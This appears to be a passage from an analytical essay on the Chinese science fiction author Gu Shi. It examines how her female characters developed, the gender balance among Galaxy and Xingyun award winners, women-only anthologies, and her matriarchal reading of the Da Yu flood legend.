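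The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction reports that Gu has denied writing in a particularly "female" voice. It gives no date, so she may have said this before she changed her mind. But she may still reject that description, since the critics who proposed it were treating an interest in feelings as a sign of the author's sex. Regina Kanyu Wang met a cruder version of this assumption at a reading, where someone asked why she didn't just write romance novels, as Yao recounts in *Female authors emerge in Chinese sci-fi and fantasy* (March 2022).

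By then Gu was already talking about women writers as a group. Yao quotes her telling a seminar that she felt it was "a responsibility of female authors" to write more powerful female characters, so that younger readers would find women working as architects, planners and astronauts.

### From male leads to sixteen women

Gu grew up on translated science fiction. According to RADII, her generation mostly read Western novels from the 1970s and 1980s, which had few women in them. At first she wrote male protagonists in what she calls a "translation style", prose that sounds like the Chinese versions of those books.

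Powerful women did appear in her early work, but usually through male characters. In "Reflection" (2013), the character who can see the future is a woman, but she is one of two personalities in a man's body. In the roundtable *Can Chinese Science Fiction Transcend Binary Thinking?* (Ma, Chan and colleagues, 2021), Frederike Schneider-Vielsäcker, a scholar of Chinese literature, says she thinks the story blurs the line between male and female, but points out that this woman can exist only inside a man. Readers likewise see the scientist in "Chimera" through her husband and son.

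Gu told 36Kr that all sixteen characters in "Introduction to *2181 Overture*, Second Edition" are women. In a cast like this, one woman can be greedy or wrong without standing for the rest. A single capable woman among fifteen men would look like an exception, and readers might take her faults for the faults of women in general. However, a story without men can't show how men treat women.

Wang told the American magazine Lightspeed that the story inspired her own "A Record of Lost Time", in which people use a product that makes them more efficient but has a hidden drawback. She imagined all her narrators as women or nonbinary people but did not make this clear in the text, so some readers will presumably picture men.

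Gu draws on women she knows, which guards against writing role models instead of people, an easy mistake for a writer who feels a duty to portray powerful women. The World of Chinese reports that she wants to portray women who can "hold their own", like those she meets in real life. She had early examples in her family. Her mother comes from a family of many sisters, who organise the family gatherings, and her father's mother was a college graduate, which was rare at the time. Yet Gu already knew these women when she was writing male leads, so her reading seems to have shaped her early fiction more than her family did.

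Liang Ling, who sat on the March 2026 panel with Gu, had a similar experience. She learned to write science fiction from classics mostly by men, and she has said her early female characters were often somebody's daughter, wife or girlfriend. She now writes women whose stories stand on their own, and sometimes plays down gender.

### Prizes and juries

To support her view of the prizes, Gu told 36Kr that in the past often only one of seven or eight winners was a woman. She said juries of seven later had at least two women, and six in one year.

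The published lists of Galaxy winners roughly support the first figure. Locus' *2019 Galaxy and Morningstar Awards* (2019) lists seven writers as winners for novel, novella, short story, newcomer and web novel, and Gu seems to be the only woman. Locus' *2017 Galaxy Awards* (2017) lists six fiction winners, including at least two women, Gu and Xia Jia. The fan's phrase "only men" fits 2014, when five men won the fiction prizes, according to File 770's *China's Galaxy Awards at 25*.

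The Xingyun results changed more sharply. Locus' *Xingyun Awards Winners* (2018) lists men as the winners of all three main fiction prizes in November 2018. Men won all three again in April 2021, according to Locus' *11th Chinese Nebula Awards Winners* (2021), although a woman, Mu Ming, was named best new writer. The table covers five ceremonies, with women in bold.

| Xingyun ceremony | Novel | Novella | Short story |
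|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Jiang Bo | Chen Qiufan | Baoshu |
| April 2021 | Qi Yue | Baoshu | Chen Qiufan |
| October 2021 | Xie Yunning | **Cheng Jingbo** | **Gu Shi** |
| December 2022 | Liang Qingsan | Wanxiang Fengnian | **Liang Ling** |
| May 2024 | Liu Yang | **Zhou Wen** | **Cheng Jingbo** |

Women won none of the first six prizes and five of the next nine. The juries may or may not explain the change. Yao confirms that six of the seven Xingyun jurors in 2021 were women, with the critic Dai Jinhua as chair, but there were two ceremonies that year, with opposite results, and Yao doesn't specify which one this jury decided. If it was the April ceremony, this jury gave all three prizes to men. However, Yao goes on to introduce Gu as the winner of the best short story award, which suggests October.

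Even if it was October, the jury is only one possible cause. Juries choose from a shortlist, and File 770's *2021 Xingyun Awards for Chinese Science Fiction* (2021) shows that Gu's four rivals for best short story included another woman, Chen Qian. Women could also win before the change, as Gu did in 2016 when she shared the gold award for best novella with Zhang Ran, a man, according to Amazing Stories' *Final Results for 2016 Galaxy Award and Chinese Nebula Award* (2016).

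A count of winners also can't reveal bias without a count of the women who were publishing. If women wrote a fifth of the eligible stories, one female winner in seven would be close to what chance would produce. But that fifth might itself be the result of unfair treatment. In an essay summarised by The World of Chinese, the writer and translator Xueting Christine Ni argues that mainstream Chinese publishing has strongly favoured male authors since the 1950s. If so, women are at a disadvantage before a jury reads anything. Gu seems to recognise this, because she told the 2022 seminar that women's work is easily overlooked without enough women "on juries or in editorial positions".

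### *The Strange Girl*

Gu has since edited an anthology herself, *The Strange Girl* (2026), which includes one of her own stories. It is rated 8.5 out of 10 on Douban, a Chinese review site, though people who dislike the idea of a women's anthology probably didn't buy it.

It follows several similar books. Wang listed three of them in the roundtable with Ma and colleagues:

- *Her*, edited by Cheng Jingbo, covers thirty years of women's science fiction.
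- *Her Science Fiction*, in four volumes, has a male editor, Chen Qiufan.
- *The Way Spring Arrives*, which Wang edited with Yu Chen, includes Gu's "To Procure Jade".

The last of these grew out of a lunch in New York in 2019, where editors at the publisher Tor complained that the Chinese science fiction on sale in America felt like an "old boys' club". So foreign readers who wondered where the Chinese women were had been seeing a selection that American publishers helped choose.

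When people object that nobody publishes all-male anthologies, Wang answers that Chinese publishers often have, and still do, without advertising the fact. After publishing a short history of Chinese science fiction, she realised that she had told it from a male-dominated point of view, and she wrote a second one about women. It includes Xue Shaohui, who translated Jules Verne's *Around the World in Eighty Days* with her husband in 1900.

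Choosing authors by gender doesn't have to contradict what Gu told the fan in 2017, though it may seem to. An editor can limit a book to women and then pick the stories purely on their merits, just as other anthologies limit themselves to one country. But choosing this way does mean giving up the idea that judging texts fairly is enough, because fair judges can't reward a story that nobody has shown them.

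### Da Yu's wife

Gu found another missing woman in the legend behind "City of Choice". While Da Yu was away taming the flood, his wife was at home with the son who would succeed him. According to RADII, Gu asked how the wife could have raised him alone, and decided that the only plausible answer was a matriarchal society.

In the best-known version of the legend, Yu passes his own door three times without going in. In another, his wife turns to stone and their son is born when the stone splits open, which leaves even less room for the boy's childhood.

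But the answer doesn't follow. Soldiers' and sailors' wives have raised children alone in many male-dominated societies, and a leader's wife would probably have had relatives or servants to help her. The legend is also evidence against the answer, because Yu's son is traditionally the first king to inherit the throne from his father. The storytellers could just as well have said nothing about the wife because men ruled their society and nobody thought her work worth recording.

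The word "matriarchal" may also be stronger than what Gu said. The usual Chinese term, *muxi*, refers to descent through the mother, which English translations often confuse with rule by women. Descent through the mother did exist in ancient China. DNA from Fujia, a Neolithic site in Shandong, indicates that a community there buried its dead with their mothers' kin between about 2750 and 2500 BC, some centuries before the traditional date of Yu's reign. That makes part of Gu's idea more believable, but such a community can still have male chiefs, and one village doesn't show how the rest of the country lived. The earliest surviving writing about Yu dates from more than a thousand years after he supposedly lived, so he may not have existed.

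Dai Jinhua, the critic who chaired the Xingyun jury, gives a further reason for caution. As Wang summarises her in the roundtable, the modern Chinese idea of "female" as a gender dates only from the early twentieth century, when it came from the West. Older thought used yin and yang, which depend on each other and can change places. Asking which sex ruled in Yu's time may therefore not suit the period very well.

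None of this harms the novelette. Chi Hui put a matriarchy on an alien planet in "Nest of Insects" (2008), and a writer is free to imagine one in China's past too. Gu's inference is a guess about history, but it gave her a reason to take the wife, a minor figure in the legend, and make her a central character and the planner.

### Gods who bear children

"Killing the God", a story in *2181 Overture*, also draws on Chinese myth. Its two protagonists can use supernatural powers to change gender, and the early chapters leave readers unsure of either one's gender. They can still bear children, so some critics complained that the story keeps to traditional gender norms and the usual division of labour. According to RADII, Gu replied that each work can address only certain themes, and that dwelling on what she failed to challenge would hold her back.

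She is right that no story can challenge everything, but gender is one of this story's themes, so the critics were not asking for a different story. A better defence might be that childbearing has a different meaning when either parent can do it. The couple can then share or trade the job, and whether the story is conventional depends on who ends up doing it and why. If the same god always becomes a woman to have the children and then stays at home with them, the criticism is fair.

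Schneider-Vielsäcker's comments in the roundtable may explain why this bothers readers. She identifies three stereotyped female roles in recent Chinese science fiction, the mother, the love interest and the prostitute, and finds the mother common in women's writing too. Tushan Jiao is a mother, though she also has a profession and the master key to the city's evacuation system.

Gu's reply seems a little inconsistent with her own history, since she changed her writing because readers asked about what it left out. But those readers had noticed a pattern across her work, while the critics of "Killing the God" were judging one story, and an omission that is harmless in one story can matter a great deal when it appears in all of them.

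### Who gets asked

Gu treats the foreigners' questions as a favour, but Wang is more suspicious of them. In their conversation with Chan around 2020, Wang said that such questions always come from the dominant group. Westerners ask other people what makes their work non-Western, and men ask everyone else about the feminist side of their stories, but "no one questions what's American about American SF".

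Mia Chen Ma, who chaired the roundtable, sees the same imbalance in how critics read. When a man writes about a suffering body, they often take it to represent a nation's trauma, but when a woman does, they assume she is writing about herself. Readers who accept Gu's idea that her gender gives her something special to offer may also look for her life in her stories and pay less attention to what she says about cities or machines.

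Although the question was unfair in this way, Gu learned something from answering it. But her description of the result at the 2022 seminar suggests she felt some pressure too. She said that writers who go abroad face questions about their identity, and "the only way is to go back to your own cultural roots to explore". Wang told Yao that more Chinese science fiction writers were turning to myth. This was new for a genre that China had imported, and foreign curiosity may be part of the reason.

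Gu knows that Chinese writers can draw on more than old legends. In the conversation with Chan, she pointed to a scene from Cao Fei's film *Nova* in which elderly people practise tai chi with lightsabers from *Star Wars*. She said her generation grew up with both, and that the distance between them is smaller than people might think. By that standard, her early stories in a translated style were already Chinese in a way, since they came from what a girl in Beijing could find to read.

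Foreign readers don't all want the same thing, either. Some complained that they found nothing Chinese in Gu's early work. New York University students who later read her stories for a course said the stories "could happen in Beijing but also in New York", which RADII presents as a compliment.
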